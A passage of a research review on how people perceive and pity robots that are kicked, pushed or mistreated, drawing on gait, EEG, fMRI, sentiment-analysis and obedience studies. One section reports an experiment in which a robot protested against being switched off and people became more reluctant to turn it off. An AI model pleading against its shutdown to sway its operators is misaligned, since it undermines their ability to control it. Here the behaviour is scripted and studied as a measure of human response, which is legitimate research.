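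Speed may also matter. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched a robot arm pick up and put down an object with different timings, and they rated it as more animate when it withdrew faster at the end (p < .05). With so few people and so many comparisons, the result could easily be chance.

Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on animal-like gait, reported in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*. They simulated a four-legged robot the size of a toy poodle with either a rigid spine or one of four kinds of spine movement, including one copied from real dogs. Forty-nine people watched 18 videos, each showing three versions walking, trotting or turning side by side, and chose the most and least natural.

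Overall, participants found the real-dog movement the least natural, behind even the rigid spine. They found a regular spine movement that the researchers had optimised by computer the most natural. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the dog data suited an animal whose size and weight distribution differed from the robot's. Some participants said that large spine movements looked robotic, while others found them lively. In 97.7% of the votes, the robot people chose as the most natural was also the one they most wanted to interact with. However, the experiment measured naturalness, and a robot can look alive without looking natural.

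Researchers have given less attention to whether a human-like gait makes a robot look alive. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) measured the Unitree G1 humanoid at 28 walking speeds and found that its gait was least human-like when it walked slowly. No viewers judged the gaits, so the study does not show whether the faster ones also look more alive. *Toward an Expressive Bipedal Robot* (2018) animated a simple two-legged figure in several ways and asked people whether labels such as "Stagger" fitted its gaits. Most agreed with the labels. One said that the staggering figure seemed about to topple over, and another saw a "slow tired pace" in a gait labelled "Drag". Because the researchers supplied the labels, these answers are weak evidence of what viewers would have seen unprompted.

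Changing a real Spot's behaviour also changes how people respond to it. In *Safe Spot* (2024), the robot behaved in a dominant or a submissive way as it walked towards people or crossed their path. Every participant met both versions, and the paper reports that people felt safer with the submissive one, although they moved around both in much the same way.

The evidence comparing legs with wheels comes from a study of guide robots. In *Can Quadruped Navigation Robots be Used as Guide Dogs?* (2022), blind and partially sighted people followed a four-legged or a wheeled robot. The wheeled robot took less effort to use, and 79% of participants rated it equal or better whichever scale they used. The study did not measure how alive the robots seemed, and many of the participants could not have seen the gait clearly.

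### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have changed a robot's gait in push videos while keeping its body the same. Comparing existing push videos can't isolate the effect of gait, because Spot, Atlas and BigDog differ in shape, sound and treatment as well as in how they recover.

A suitable experiment would show one simulated robot receiving the same measured push, followed by one of these responses:

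- It takes quick corrective steps and continues on its way.
- It absorbs the push with its feet planted.
- It stays rigid and topples over.
- It takes the corrective steps but does not go back to its task.

Researchers would need a version of each film without the push, to separate the effect of the robot's gait from the effect of seeing someone strike it. They could also delay the corrective steps to see whether the robot looks less alive when its response no longer seems connected to the blow. A different group of people should watch each version without sound and rate how alive the robot looks and, separately, how much effort, fear and persistence it seems to show.

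Showing the same movements on a dog-like body and on a plain box with legs would separate the effects of movement and appearance. *EEG theta and Mu oscillations during perception of human and robot actions* used a version of this method, filming an android making identical movements with its human-like covering on and with its wiring and metal arms exposed. To compare legs with wheels, researchers could use a robot that has both, like the one that began to walk when Liu and colleagues locked its wheels.

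If the corrective steps made the box look as alive as the dog, the movement would be enough to explain the impression. But if only the dog-like body looked alive, viewers would be responding to what looks like a familiar animal in trouble, and a less dog-like Spot might have drawn far fewer complaints.

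## What viewers feel when they watch a robot being struck

A person may see a stumbling robot as alive and still feel nothing for it, so researchers have to test feelings separately. The main experiments used a toy dinosaur, a mechanical hand and photographs of robot faces instead of push tests, so their results apply to Spot only to the extent that Spot resembles these.

### A toy dinosaur and a brain scanner

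Pleo is a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur and roughly the size of a small dog. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed each participant one video in which someone treats Pleo kindly and another in which someone tortures it. According to Bushwick, in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, there were 40 volunteers, and Pleo purred and babbled in response to affection but cried and choked in response to abuse. Some participants had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand, while the others had never seen it.

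The torture video produced more physiological arousal, measured by skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Participants also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after it than after the friendly video, and they expressed concern for the robot. Spending ten minutes with Pleo beforehand made no difference. This suggests that viewers don't need to know a robot to feel bad about its treatment, although ten minutes is short and a study of 40 people could easily miss a small effect. Researchers later filmed the faces of 62 people as they watched videos of Pleo, and their expressions showed signs of unpleasantness more often during the torture video.

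Arousal shows that a video affected people but not how, since disgust, alarm and suppressed laughter can all make someone sweat. In IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots*, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten recalls that the idea of a Pleo video amused her and that she also "felt kind of bad for the little dinosaur robot". Pleo also cries, which Spot does not, so the experiment may overstate what people feel about a robot that only staggers.

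The same group then compared a robot with a person. In *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Putten, Schulte and colleagues scanned 14 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity, while they watched someone treat a human, a robot or an object affectionately or violently. The human wore green, the robot was small and green, and the object was a green box.

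The researchers found no difference between viewers' brain responses to affectionate treatment of the robot and of the human. Brain responses to violent treatment did differ. Viewers seemed more distressed by violence against the human, and they also said they were. IEEE Spectrum reports that the researchers were still surprised by how similar the responses were, because they had expected a much weaker response to the robot.

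With only fourteen people, the study could have missed a real difference in how they responded to the affectionate videos, so it cannot establish that the responses were the same. The difference in their responses to the violent videos is more informative, although differences found in small samples tend to look larger than they are.

### A knife beside a robot's hand

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp and can time the brain's response to within a few milliseconds. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG from 15 students, 12 of them men, as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. The painful pictures showed everyday accidents, such as a knife cutting a finger. In the harmless versions, the blade was a short distance away. Each picture appeared for half a second,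 and each student completed 112 trials for each combination of hand (human or robot) and situation (painful or harmless).

Much of the analysis concerns the P3, a rise and fall in voltage from about 350 to 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Earlier experiments had found a larger P3 when people saw humans in painful situations. In the second half of the P3, from 500 milliseconds on, painful pictures produced a larger voltage than harmless ones (p < .001), and the effect did not differ significantly between human and robot hands.

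In the first half, by contrast, the painful pictures had a significant effect for human hands (p = .018) but not for robot hands (p = .381). An effect can be significant in one condition and not in another without the two conditions really differing, so these results don't show that the response to a robot starts later. When Suzuki and colleagues tested the difference itself, they got p = .079, which misses the usual threshold of .05, and they advise caution about it.

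The difference between human and robot hands was clearer in the students' ratings. After the recording, they rated how much pain the hand's owner felt and how unpleasant each picture was to look at. They rated painful pictures higher on both scales, and the increase was larger for human hands than for robot hands.

In the pictures, the robot hand was also larger than the human hand and had less colour contrast, and people took longer to judge whether it was in pain. Suzuki and colleagues argue that poor visibility would have affected earlier brain responses, not the P3. They acknowledge that their robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, and that a hand without fingers might not have the same effect.

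The students' task is a bigger problem for applying the result to push videos. Between the recorded pictures, they had to judge whether other pictures were painful, which kept their attention on pain. Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier work in which the late response shrank when people did not attend to pain. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they are looking for pain in a robot's hand, but someone who comes across a film of Spot may be looking at how it climbs stairs.

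A stronger brain response does not always mean more feeling for the victim. Between 300 and 350 milliseconds, viewers' brains produced a larger voltage in response to a cut robot hand than to a cut human hand. The researchers suggest this is because a knife cutting a robot looks odd.

For *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (2026), Chin, Haring and colleagues edited photographs of ten people and ten robots so that a needle pierced each face. They then asked 63 people online to describe what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common answer for both, with 179 mentions for robots and 167 for humans. "Broken" came up 35 times for the robots. However, the question implied that the robots were feeling something, so the answers may describe what the pictures show rather than what people believe about robots.

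In the main experiment, 39 students rated the pain in each face from 1 to 5 while sensors on their foreheads used light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The needle raised the pain ratings for robots and humans by almost exactly the same amount, whereas in the hand experiment, injury raised the ratings more for humans. Human faces scored higher overall (p = .002), but they did so even when nothing was touching them.

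The brain measurements showed no difference between viewers' responses to human and robot faces, but they also showed no difference between responses to pierced and untouched faces. If the measurements couldn't detect a response to a needle in a human face, they can't show that people respond to robots in the same way. Chin and colleagues did find that students who said they became anxious when others were in distress had more activity at one recording site when they saw pierced faces, whether human or robot.

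### The media equation

Much of this research starts from the media equation, a theory that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out in a 1996 book of the same name. They argued that people unintentionally apply social rules to computers and other media, responding to them as if they were real social actors. If this is right, a viewer can pity Spot while knowing it is a machine.

The Pleo experiment supports the idea that the reaction is automatic, because people can't easily make themselves sweat to please a researcher, whereas they can exaggerate their concern on a questionnaire. Moral judgements also fit the theory. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 clips with different levels of violence and found no significant difference in how moral they judged the same behaviour to be when the target was a human or a robot.

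The word "equation" also implies that people treat machines and humans alike, but the evidence is mostly against that. Viewers in the scanner were more concerned about the human, and Suzuki's students thought injury hurt the human hand more. The difference also appears when people do the harm themselves. Tolj and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu told people to shock or "kill" a robot. It borrowed from Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. The participants in the robot experiment showed less concern about harming the robot than people show about harming a human, and their willingness depended partly on how intelligent the robot seemed.

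An earlier review by Chin, Haring and Kim (2023), *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, describes a similar pattern among bystanders. People in one experiment thought it wrong to bully either a human or a robot but were less likely to step in for the robot, so people may care less about a robot's mistreatment even when they judge it wrong.

This leaves a weaker version of the theory, in which knowing that the victim is a machine reduces the reaction but doesn't remove it. Even the evidence that the reaction is automatic is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because in several of them the researchers told participants to look for pain.

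### What 103,413 YouTube comments show

Tolj and colleagues studied YouTube comments because, unlike laboratory participants, YouTube viewers choose what they watch and aren't answering researchers' questions. They selected 13 videos, including the films of Atlas and SpotMini, a news clip of Spot, and several of people harassing food-delivery robots on the pavement. They left out one because it had only 169 comments. The other 12 provided 103,413 comments: 58,826 about humanoids, 27,193 about delivery robots and 17,394 about animal-like robots.

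Six programs labelled each comment as positive, neutral or negative. The simplest, VADER, looks words up in a list of emotional terms. Two others are language models trained on tweets. The remaining three, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are general-purpose language models that followed the researchers' written instructions.

To check the programs, two people labelled 900 of the most-liked comments by hand. They agreed on 682 of them, about 76%. On those, Gemma gave the same label 85% of the time and VADER 63%. General-purpose models such as Gemma had an advantage, because the researchers wrote the models' instructions after the hand labelling and included examples from the same comments.

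Tolj and colleagues then analysed only those comments on which several programs agreed:

| Programs that agreed | Comments | Share of all comments | Link between robot type and sentiment (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER and the two tweet-trained models | 57,766 | 55.9% | 0.085 |
| The three general-purpose models | 67,164 | 64.9% | 0.061 |
| All six | 27,427 | 26.5% | 0.032 |

Among the comments that all six models labelled the same way, negative ones clearly outnumbered the rest for every type of robot. The general-purpose models also labelled most comments negative. With VADER and the tweet-trained models, negative comments led by a wide margin only for delivery robots. For humanoids, neutral comments were nearly as common, and for animal-like robots, neutral comments slightly outnumbered negative ones.

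Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of categories go together. It starts from a statistic called chi-squared (χ²), which compares the number of comments in each combination of robot type and sentiment with the number that would be there if robot type made no difference. With three types, three sentiments and n comments, the formula is:

V = √(χ² / 2n)

For the comments on which all six programs agreed, χ² was 57.46, so V = √(57.46 / 54,854) ≈ 0.032. V is 0 when every robot type has the same mix of sentiments and 1 when the robot type completely determines the sentiment label.

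Chi-squared grows with the number of comments, so with tens of thousands of them even a trivial difference is statistically significant. All three differences here were significant (p < .001). V corrects for sample size, so it is a better measure of how much the robot's type matters. All three V values are below 0.1, a range that Tolj and colleagues call negligible to small.

### Counting "poor robot"

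Commenters wrote "poor robot" 379 times about humanoids, 93 times about animal-like robots and 88 times about delivery robots. At first sight humanoids get about four times as much pity as robot dogs. But there were also more than three times as many comments about humanoids in the set where these counts come from. Dividing each count by the number of comments in its group gives a fairer comparison:

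| Phrase in negative comments | Animal-like | Humanoid | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "poor robot" | 93 (8.8 per 1,000) | 379 (11.2 per 1,000) | 88 (6.6 per 1,000) |
| "stop robot abuse" | 30 (2.9 per 1,000) | 52 (1.5 per 1,000) | – |
| "feel bad robot" | 59 (12.5 per 1,000) | 289 (17.7 per 1,000) | 21 (3.3 per 1,000) |
| "stop bullying" | 50 (10.6 per 1,000) | 191 (11.7 per 1,000) | – |
| "poor Austin" | – | – | 224 (35.1 per 1,000) |

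The first two rows use the 57,766 comments on which VADER and the tweet-trained models agreed, and the other three rows use the 27,427 on which all six programs agreed. A dash means Tolj and colleagues give no count in their discussion.

By raw count, "poor robot" is four times as common for humanoids as for animal-like robots, but its rate is only about 1.3 times as high. "Stop robot abuse" also has a higher raw count for humanoids, but its rate is nearly twice as high for animal-like robots. The delivery robots seem to draw little pity because viewers who expressed it often used the name Austin, which belongs to a robot in three of the delivery robot videos.

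Tolj and colleagues write that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' well-being. Only about one comment in a hundred contains "poor robot", and such phrases are much too rare to establish that claim. It therefore depends on the comments labelled "negative", and that label covers more than concern.

### What a negative comment expresses

The instructions for the general-purpose models defined sympathy, sadness and moral condemnation as negative. They also counted jokes about robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge as negative, on the grounds that such jokes reflect a fear of robots. A comment that pities Atlas therefore gets the same label as one that expects Atlas to kill everybody. The negative comments about animal-like robots included 218 references to *Black Mirror*, a television series with an episode about murderous robot dogs. VADER and the tweet-trained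 models usually labeled such references neutral.

This also limits what the small values of V can show. If viewers pitied humanoids more and feared robot dogs more, the share of negative comments could be the same for both.

Requiring all six programs to agree left no science-fiction references among the negative comments, and phrases of sympathy dominated the resulting set. But the requirement also excluded nearly three-quarters of the comments. One of the programs, VADER, classifies comments by their individual words, so a comment had little chance of being included unless its wording was plainly emotional. Sarcasm is harder to classify this way than a phrase like "poor robot", and Tolj and colleagues acknowledge that their method left much of it out.

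The comparison between robot types also depends heavily on a few videos. About 80% of the comments on humanoids came from "Atlas, The Next Generation", and about 92% of those on animal-like robots came from "Testing Robustness". These videos differ in more than the robot's shape, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of shape.

Commenters are also self-selected. Someone who found the Atlas video mildly interesting probably closed it without writing anything, while someone who was upset or had thought of a joke had a reason to post. Tolj and colleagues add that YouTube's users are younger than the general population and that early comments can set the tone for later ones. The researchers found several of the videos by searching for words such as "robot bullied", so some viewers had read the word "bully" in the title before they watched, and a comment that says "stop bullying" may partly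 repeat the title.

Tolj and colleagues report that comments on the Atlas film overwhelmingly focused on the brief moments of abuse, even though the film lasts 2 minutes 41 seconds and includes scenes in which nobody interferes with the robot. The evidence they cite is the five most-liked comments for each type of robot. That is a small sample, but likes also come from people who didn't comment. If this holds more widely, a company that adds a few seconds of shoving to a film about walking and lifting can expect viewers to talk about the shoving.

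People can feel for a robot without seeing anyone attack it. Tolj and colleagues mention a study of 2,067 TikTok comments on delivery robots. Most of the comments were positive, and some viewers sympathised with robots that were stuck or struggling. Seeing a robot in difficulty may be enough to evoke sympathy, and a kick can cause that difficulty.

### Tweets about Spot

Twitter users seem to have been more afraid of Boston Dynamics' robots than sorry for them. Jeremy Moses and Geoff Ford studied these reactions for *See Spot save lives* (2021), an article on the military uses of four-legged robots. In The Conversation, they say they studied 88,970 tweets about Spot from 2007 to 2020. Spot first appeared in 2015, so the earliest tweets must concern older machines such as BigDog.

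Ford explains in *Text analysis* that he extended VADER to show which words made tweets score as positive or negative, then examined those words in context. Prominent negative words included "terrifying", "war" and "doomed". Moses and Ford also found dark humour, sarcasm and suspicion about the robots' purpose, with repeated references to the military, Google and the *Terminator* films. Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive, dismissed such reactions as "fiction". Moses and Ford disagree, pointing out that military money helped develop the technology and that the French armed forces had tested Spot in combat exercises.

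These findings are compatible with the YouTube study. Moses and Ford collected tweets about the robots in general, whereas Tolj and colleagues chose videos in which someone mistreats a robot. The same person could feel sorry for Spot when a man kicks it and uneasy when the police buy one. A program that only counts negative words would score both reactions the same way.

### Sympathy or empathy

Many of these researchers say they are studying empathy. Oliver Quick, whose argument Tolj and colleagues adopt, objects that they are often measuring sympathy. Empathy in the narrow sense means feeling what another feels, as when a person sees someone frightened and becomes frightened too, while knowing where the feeling came from. Sympathy means feeling sorrow or concern for someone. A parent whose child is terrified of a harmless spider can sympathise without sharing the terror.

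Quick's example is an earlier experiment on mistreated robots, in which researchers asked viewers how sorry they felt for the protagonist. Feeling sorry for a robot is sympathy, even if the researchers call the answer an empathy score. "Poor robot" and the concern people expressed for Pleo are also expressions of sympathy.

Some psychologists reject this distinction and count sympathy as part of empathy. The 2023 review by Chin, Haring and Kim deliberately uses "empathy" for a broad range of feelings directed at others. By that definition, the earlier experiments did measure empathy. But "viewers empathise with robots" can still suggest that viewers have detected a feeling in the robot and come to share it, which need not be true for them to pity it.

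The brain studies are ambiguous evidence of empathy in the narrow sense. Some of the regions that respond to other people's pain also respond to a person's own, but they can respond for other reasons too. A larger P3 could mean that a student shared an imagined pain, felt sorry for the robot or just disliked looking at knives. Some of the response may be personal distress, the viewer's own discomfort at an unpleasant scene. A viewer who looks away when the hockey stick comes out may be avoiding that discomfort and not thinking about Atlas at all.

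## How a robot's shape, sounds and story change the sympathy it gets

People feel sorrier for some mistreated robots than for others. The simplest explanation is that a robot gets more sympathy the more human it looks. Several experiments support some version of this idea, but the robots they compare usually differ in more than looks. A cry, a name or a story can also change how people respond to the same robot body.

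### From mechanical to human-like

In an early online experiment, reported in *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots* (2008), Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues showed 120 participants scenes of humans mistreating four robots that ranged from mechanical-looking to human-looking. The participants empathised more strongly with the more human-looking robots. How empathetic they were in general did not predict how much they empathised with the robots. If people felt for robots in the same way as they feel for each other, the most empathetic participants should have felt the most for the robots.

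*Degrees of Empathy* (Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues, 2019) added a person, an animal and everyday objects to the comparison. In the study, 163 students in Italy watched seven two-second clips in which a man pushed or threw a person, a cat, Boston Dynamics' Atlas or Spot, a smartphone, a Rubik's cube, or a machine-like robot that looked like a cross between a robot vacuum cleaner and a Mars rover.

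Students felt sadder and more sorry for the cat than for the person, and little or nothing for the objects. They felt similarly about Atlas and the person, while Spot came about halfway between the person and the objects. Atlas and Spot fit the simple hypothesis, but the cat doesn't, because it looks much less human than Atlas yet got more sympathy. People may care about a cat because they know it can suffer.

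Women felt sorrier for Spot than men did, averaging 2.84 on a six-point scale compared with 2.09. Students who used a robot vacuum cleaner felt sorrier for the machine-like robot than those who didn't (2.00 compared with 1.34), but this could be chance, because the researchers looked at about a dozen such links with familiar objects and pets.

The students also rated how they imagined each target felt, on scales from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy) and from 1 (relaxed) to 9 (activated):

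| Target | Imagined happiness | Imagined arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 | 5.72 |
| Person | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Spot | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| Atlas | 4.66 | 3.37 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 | 2.56 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.31 | 2.57 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 | 2.73 |

Students felt more for Atlas than for Spot, but they imagined Spot as slightly unhappier and more agitated. The difference in imagined feelings is too small to rely on, and both robots' happiness ratings are close to 5, the neutral midpoint. Still, the ratings don't support the idea that people pitied Atlas more because they thought it was suffering more.

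The clips also differed in how much of the attacker they showed, which could explain why Atlas and the person evoked similar feelings. Viewers saw the attacker's whole body only when he pushed the person or Atlas. In the other clips they saw just a foot or a hand. An attack may look more hostile when the attacker is in full view, whatever the target looks like.

The order of the clips also affected the ratings. The person's average arousal rating was 5.17 in one order and 2.88 in another, a larger gap than the one between the person and the Rubik's cube in the table. Since clip order can shift ratings that far, small differences between robots don't mean much.

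Küster and colleagues compared Atlas and Spot using longer videos from Boston Dynamics. Each of 160 people watched one randomly chosen video. It showed either Atlas or Spot, with or without someone striking or obstructing the robot, or a Roomba vacuuming. When someone struck or obstructed the robot, participants thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than Spot did (p = .006), even though they generally credited Spot with more of a mind. Atlas also received higher ratings with this treatment than without it (p = .002), but Spot's ratings did not differ significantly.

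Participants also judged the treatment of Atlas to be more wrong, rating it 3.13 on average, compared with 3.91 for Spot, on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). This result is fragile because only 65 people saw a robot being struck and the difference was barely significant (p = .048). It was no longer significant when Küster and colleagues accounted for participants' gender (p = .060).

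### A spider, a two-legged robot and a humanoid

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of shapes: a six-legged "spider" robot, a simple two-legged robot and a humanoid. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, since both papers describe 201 participants with the same average age and numbers of men and women. They therefore count as one piece of evidence.

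Each participant watched one of three online videos, about 35 seconds long, and then answered questions about it. While they watched, software used their webcams to detect angry facial expressions. The averages were:

| Measure | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
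| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People reported significantly more anger after watching the two-legged robot or the humanoid than after watching the spider. There was a moderate gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two-legged robot and the spider, while the two-legged robot and the humanoid differed by only 0.07 points. The results for guilt are weaker. The 2025 paper reports that both robots made people feel significantly guiltier than the spider did, but in its table, only the two-legged robot differed significantly from the spider (p < .05).

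These differences may come from what people did to the robots. In the spider video, someone breaks off the robot's legs one by one. In the other two, people laugh at the robot, kick it and push it over. The spider was damaged the most but provoked the least anger, perhaps because viewers thought they were seeing a damage test. One viewer thought the people were watching to see whether the robot "adapted to having shorter legs". Laughing at a robot is harder to see as part of a test, so viewers of the other two videos may have been reacting to the mockery.

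To isolate the effect of shape, researchers would have to show the same act against each robot. Bartneck and Keijsers showed identical behaviour towards a human and a robot. Yang and colleagues used internet videos, so the attacks were unmatched.

The 2025 paper also describes the third robot inconsistently, as "fully humanoid" in its account of the experiment but as "animal-like" and "four-legged" in its analysis of the written answers. The 2026 paper identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which is a humanoid. The viewers' comments also fit a humanoid robot. One objected to mistreating "a mechanical object that resembles a human", and another said that a toaster that looked like a human being would still be a toaster.

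Some viewers compared the robot's treatment to torturing an animal, but the robot was a humanoid, which undermines the paper's claim that an animal-like shape led people to think about animal rights. One viewer wrote that it seemed defenceless, "somewhat like a child or animal". The robot's apparent helplessness may have prompted the comparison more than its shape did.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost human and make people uneasy. He thought the liking would return only when a robot was very hard to tell from a person. This dip in liking is called the uncanny valley. A common explanation is that a human appearance leads people to expect human movement, so mechanical movement disturbs them.

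Yang and colleagues argue that the two-legged robot was the most uncanny of the three and drew the most anger in viewers' faces. They call this an "inverted uncanny valley". If the usual valley applied to sympathy, an almost human robot would get less of it than a plainer machine. In their view, a robot that is neither clearly human nor clearly a machine doesn't fit familiar ideas of cruelty or property damage, so viewers find its treatment harder to judge and react more strongly.

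The data give this idea little support. The two-legged robot would have to fall between the other two in human-likeness, but viewers did not rate it significantly less human-like than the humanoid (p = .20). Yang and colleagues measured uncanniness on two scales, eeriness and "spine-tingling". The two-legged robot scored significantly higher than the humanoid on spine-tingling but not on eeriness, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues nevertheless claim in the paper's text that both differences were significant.

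The facial anger is also weak evidence. The software counted angry expressions that lasted less than a second, and viewers averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.89. Because the count can't go below zero, a spread that wide means most viewers probably showed no anger and a few showed several expressions. Those few could account for much of the two-legged robot's higher count. The viewers' own reports of anger show no similar peak for that robot.

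Even with more reliable measurements, three robots would be too few to establish a peak or a valley, because the middle one could stand out for some other reason, such as how often it fell. Mori also expected the dip to come just before a robot could pass for a person, and none of the three could.

Robots that don't look human can also make people uneasy. Küster and colleagues asked participants how strongly they associated robots with words such as "scary", "strange" and "dangerous". On a nine-point scale, average discomfort was 4.64 after the Spot videos, 4.22 after the Atlas videos and 3.13 after the Roomba video, although the researchers had expected Atlas to produce the most. The Spot and Atlas averages were both significantly higher than the Roomba average. The question was about robots in general, so the answers don't show that people found Spot itself frightening.

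Chin and colleagues mention one study in which people perceived an android almost identical to a human as less empathetic than a more machine-like robot. That result concerns the android's perceived empathy, so it doesn't show whether people would pity such an android less if someone kicked it. Yang's experiment can't show this either.

### "Irrational" sympathy and moral reasoning

Participants in Yang's experiment also wrote about whether the treatment they saw was morally acceptable and whether society should protect robots. Many who saw the spider dismissed these questions. One wrote that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Noel Sharkey gave essentially the same reply to the complaints about Spot. Others thought breaking the robot was wasteful, or that property law already protected it.

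Some people who felt sorry for the spider were embarrassed about it. One "did irrationally feel bad for it" and compared the scene to torturing a spider or crab for amusement. Another found the treatment morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain". The 2025 paper describes this self-conscious sympathy as unique to the spider, but the 2026 paper quotes someone who saw a different robot and wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings."

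Viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid wrote more about the attackers. Several called the treatment bullying, and one suspected that a person who wants to mistreat a robot would also want to mistreat people. These viewers could object to the treatment even if they accepted that the robot felt nothing.

In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues examined whether people's broader moral outlook affected their answers. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They subtracted each person's average score for the last three from their average for care and fairness, and called the result "progressivism". They then split the participants at the median into 100 high scorers and 101 low scorers.

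Low scorers who saw the spider tended to say only that it was just a machine. High scorers mostly agreed but explained why their usual moral concerns didn't apply. When low scorers saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid, they often criticised the attackers' character, and about 40% of them supported some form of legal protection for robots. High scorers also criticised the attackers, but they more often discussed what society would owe robots that became sentient.

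Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human-likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, while people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The first claim is too strong, because some people felt for the spider, and about 60% of the low scorers who saw the more human-like robots opposed legal protection.

The second half is based on the researchers' interpretation of the written answers. The effect of the robot's type on the ratings did not differ significantly between high and low scorers. The main difference was that high scorers were more willing to be physically close to the robot (5.97 versus 5.46). Dividing people at the median also puts some with almost identical scores into opposite groups.

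### Cries and objections

Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, varied how a robot responded to mistreatment and also gave participants the chance to mistreat one themselves. *Can you feel sorry for a robot*, the university's account of her doctoral research, reports that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that appears distressed.

heise online's *Study*, a report by a German technology site, describes the choice they faced. They could do a boring task or put it off by shaking a robot, and the longer they shook it, the longer they could delay the task. In some cases the robot made pitiful noises and showed other reactions that people associate with pain. Wieringa's summary appears in International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*: most people "had no problem shaking a silent robot",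 but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task.

So the robot's apparent distress changed what people did as well as what they felt. This is better evidence about a single cue than the comparisons of Atlas and Spot, because the shaking was the same whether or not the robot seemed to be in pain. The signs of distress included trembling as well as sound, so the effect of sound isn't completely isolated. Some people may simply have wanted the noise to stop, as they might with a car alarm. Repeating the test with an unpleasant buzz that didn't sound like distress would show how much of the effect came from pity.

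Wieringa warns that companies could use such reactions to manipulate customers emotionally. A manufacturer that wanted people to accept rough treatment of its robots could also keep the robots silent, so that viewers would be less troubled by the same kick.

A robot can also object in words. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people spend about ten minutes planning a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game with a robot, then let them choose whether to switch it off. The robot was sociable with some participants and kept strictly to the tasks with others. With some people in each group, it protested against being switched off.

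In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people were more likely to leave a robot on when it protested against being switched off. They hesitated longest when a robot that had kept strictly to its tasks then objected emotionally. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed, so the hesitation may have been partly confusion. Leaving a robot on is also easy, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort people would make to spare it.

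People may react more strongly to a robot when they are in the same room as it. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot first appeared intelligent and then expressed a fear of losing its memory. People responded with more empathy when the robot was in front of them than when they saw it on a screen. Studies that use only videos may therefore underestimate what someone standing next to Spot would feel.

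### Names and backstories

A story can change how people treat a robot without any change to the robot itself. Kate Darling and her colleagues asked people to hit a robot with a hammer, after telling some of them about its supposed personality and experiences. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that people who heard such a backstory were less inclined to strike the robot. Chin and colleagues describe the effect as greater hesitation, though people who hesitate may still strike the robot.

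Names could work in a similar way. Horstmann and colleagues list personal names, along with stories and experiences, as things that can make a robot seem more alive. YouTube viewers pitied the delivery robot Austin by name, although it was just a box on wheels. The name may not have caused their sympathy, since people who already pitied the robot would naturally use its name if they knew it. Researchers could test this by showing the same video with and without the name.

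### When people go ahead anyway

Christoph Bartneck's experiments are the main evidence that sympathy for a robot won't necessarily protect it. In his version of Milgram's obedience study, which Horstmann and colleagues summarise, all 20 participants raised the robot's shocks to the maximum of 450 volts, although they showed compassion for it and were visibly uncomfortable. In the corresponding version of Milgram's experiment, where an actor pretended to receive the shocks, 40% of participants went to the maximum.

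In another of Bartneck's experiments, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot, a "Microbug", with a hammer. Most of them giggled or laughed. Horstmann and colleagues point out that the laughter could have been a release of tension, as Milgram had seen similar behaviour. They also doubt that the robot was lifelike enough for people to apply social rules to it.

Wieringa's participants could spare the robot by doing a dull task, whereas Bartneck's could spare it only by defying an experimenter who urged them to keep giving shocks. The results are compatible if pity for a robot is strong enough to make people accept boredom but not strong enough to make them disobey an order. An engineer who pushes a robot as part of a job is closer to Bartneck's participants, so the fact that engineers keep kicking Spot is poor evidence that they feel nothing.

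Children sometimes mistreat robots without any such pressure. In a study that Chin and colleagues review, children aged five to nine abused a robot partly because they were curious how it would react. More than half said the robot could perceive what they were doing, but they abused it anyway.

### Why YouTube comments show so little difference

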